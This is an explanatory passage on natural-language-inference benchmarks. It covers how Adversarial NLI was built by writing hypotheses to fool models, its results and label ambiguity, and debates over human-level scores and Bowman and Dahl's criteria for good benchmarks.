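The researchers gave the WiC task to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. They asked, for instance, whether "line" means the same in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". Fourteen said no, and eleven gave the official answer, yes. WiC's human score of 80% may therefore reflect the lack of a rule for how different two meanings must be to count as different, more than people misunderstanding the sentences.

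### Writing hypotheses to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test that would last longer. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A model then labelled the pair, and the writer saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the writer's label, and if they disagreed, a third decided. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed this check.

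The team did this three times, using a stronger model each time. The first was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models also trained on data from the previous rounds. The passages in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, court transcripts, WikiHow instructions and some RTE texts. The three rounds produced 162,865 training items and 3,200 test items.

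Adversarial NLI gave its writers almost the same definitions as MNLI. Only the definition of neutral changed, from a statement that "might be correct" to one that is neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect. This widens the label a little, because a statement about an unrelated subject now clearly fits.

The table gives accuracy on the three test sets and on MNLI's matched development set. Guessing would score 33%.

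| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, the same plus FEVER and Adversarial NLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| The same, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

BERT scored zero on the round 1 test set by design, because it was the opponent in that round and the set consists of its errors. The new training data raised RoBERTa's scores by more than 20 points in every round but hardly changed its MNLI score.

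RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scored 86.3% on matched MNLI, which also suggests that the labels kept their meaning. A model could hardly score that high if the two sets of annotators had used the labels very differently.

Nie and colleagues write that models do poorly from the hypotheses alone. The last row of the table doesn't quite support this, since 43% to 50% is below the 60% on MNLI but still well above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa gained only about two points from reading the passage. The researchers conclude that the items are too hard for current models to do better. Another, simpler reason for the small gain is that writers chose these items because RoBERTa got them wrong with the passage in view. They didn't choose items to defeat a hypothesis-only model, so the comparison favours that model.

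### Ambiguity in adversarial data

A writer who is trying to disagree with a model can succeed by finding a real weakness or by writing something debatable. The published error rates suggest that the second was common. Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the hypotheses, but checkers confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases, leaving 9.5% of the hypotheses as model errors.

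The check removed the worst of these. Agreement among writers and checkers on the remaining items had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 to 0.72, about the same as SNLI's 0.70. These items had already passed a test of agreement, which makes the figure less reassuring.

Adina Williams, who had led the collection of MNLI, later examined the Adversarial NLI data with Thrush and Kiela. Their paper, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, reports that an expert in linguistics spent several hundred hours sorting all 3,200 development items by the kind of inference they require. The expert found few problems, marking roughly 3% to 5% of the items as ambiguous and a similar share as wrongly labelled. In one ambiguous item, the passage describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film and the hypothesis is that it is seven years old this year, so the label depends on the date.

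Other labels have become wrong over time. Two films called *Toolbox Murders* came out in 1978 and 2004, and the hypothesis "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" has the label entailment. That label was correct in 2019 but is wrong in 2026 because the films are now older.

These percentages are one person's judgement and probably underestimate how often readers would disagree, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found divided ratings for a fifth of pairs in older datasets. An expert can also settle on a label without noticing that it depends on a choice of definition. One story says that Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers took "some" to mean "not all", as it often does in conversation, and chose contradiction. The model chose entailment, which is correct if "some" can include all,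 as it does in logic, and the item went into the dataset as a model error.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, examined whether this process affects trained models. They point out that searching for disagreement with a model may collect too many ambiguous items, while requiring the checkers to agree may remove too many. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI, on Adversarial NLI alone, and on all three datasets together, then tested each version on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each pair.

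Accuracy was about the same for all three versions. But the version trained only on adversarial data was far more confident, even on pairs that divided the annotators, and its probabilities were further from the human votes. This fits the idea that the check removes too many ambiguous items, so the model rarely sees a pair with two defensible labels. Another possible explanation, according to Li and Michael, is that the passages differ from those in SNLI and MNLI. Adding the ordinary data to the training set removed the problem.

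### Whether human-level scores mean much

Julian Michael, who co-wrote the GLUE and SuperGLUE papers, has argued that matching the human score on such tests falls far short of being equivalent to a person. Annotators label pairs in isolation, with no practical purpose to guide them. They disagree on items that need careful thought because they interpret the items or apply the guidelines differently. An ordinary accuracy score treats this disagreement as noise. A program that picks any plausible label for these items will score as well as a person, even if it doesn't detect what made people hesitate. The human score then marks the point at which the dataset can no longer be used to distinguish between programs, much like the ceiling that divided panels place on MNLI accuracy.

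Michael thought people were too unreliable on some tasks, including RTE and WiC, for the result to be of much practical use. People do agree on CommitmentBank and the Winograd puzzles, but he considered these tasks too artificial to show much about useful work. He also noted that high agreement often comes from discarding the items people disagree on. For a more demanding comparison, he recommended adversarial evaluation, in which people search for items that humans agree on and the model gets wrong.

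Lukas Finnveden, who was using benchmark results to estimate when language models could do most economically useful tasks, accepted the distinction but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that people and programs work so differently that each will be worse at some things by chance, so by the time programs are better at everything, they will be vastly better at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but people working with computers kept beating computers alone. Anyone who waited for computers to win in every situation would have dated their success at least 20 years too late. He also suspected that enough rounds of adversarial writing would produce questions that hardly ever come up in normal use.

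Later results support him on that last point. The language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested made almost no mistakes on newly written MNLI-style items but many on Adversarial NLI. A model's score on Adversarial NLI is evidently a poor guide to how well it handles plain sentences.

Those results don't test the models' own weaknesses, however, an objection Michael had already made about GPT-3. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported an NLI score, and that score was for Adversarial NLI. But the people who wrote the Adversarial NLI examples had looked for mistakes by BERT and RoBERTa. A true adversarial test of GPT-3 would have required people to look for GPT-3's mistakes.

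Finnveden and Michael were mostly answering different questions. Finnveden wanted to know when programs become useful, and a rough match with human performance may be enough for that. Michael's argument is about what a score is evidence for. He seems right about that, and the human score on MNLI is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI, MNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, became a critic of such tests. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), he and George Dahl proposed four criteria. A benchmark should test the full range of skills its task requires, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences between systems, and discourage socially harmful biases. They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

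SuperGLUE included Winogender to test for bias, while Adversarial NLI had no comparable test. Including Winogender had little effect, since most papers that reported SuperGLUE test results left out the Winogender scores.

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand test items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Adversarial NLI's 3,200 items are enough at present because even good models still make many errors on them. Most of SuperGLUE's inference tasks are too small. On its Winograd puzzles, for example, the five leading systems of 2023 scored between 95.9% and 98.6%, a difference of four items.

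Adversarial NLI does worse on the first criterion. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Such a collection leaves out whatever that model already does well, and a new model can gain as much by making different mistakes as by making fewer. Round 2 of the dataset, which was collected against RoBERTa, illustrates this. BERT scored 32.6% on it after training on SNLI, MNLI and round 1. RoBERTa scored 19.3% with the same data plus FEVER, although it was clearly better than BERT on round 1 and on MNLI. A leaderboard for round 2 would therefore have put the weaker model first.

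SuperGLUE avoids this distortion because it used BERT to choose whole tasks rather than single items. But its coverage of inference is limited. RTE mixes several kinds of inference under one label, and CommitmentBank covers only what speakers believe about embedded clauses.

Bowman and Dahl distinguish three causes of unreliable labels, which are careless mistakes, unclear guidelines and legitimate differences of interpretation. Repeated labelling can catch most of the mistakes, and both CommitmentBank and Adversarial NLI used it well. Legitimate differences call for either discarding the item or accepting more than one answer, and discarding was the main approach in both datasets. Unclear guidelines need careful planning and trial runs before anyone collects data. SuperGLUE couldn't do this for RTE, whose labels were up to 14 years old, and Adversarial NLI reused MNLI's "definitely correct"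 without a rule for words like "some". Agreement among checkers can't make up for unclear guidelines, as the item about Greg shows.
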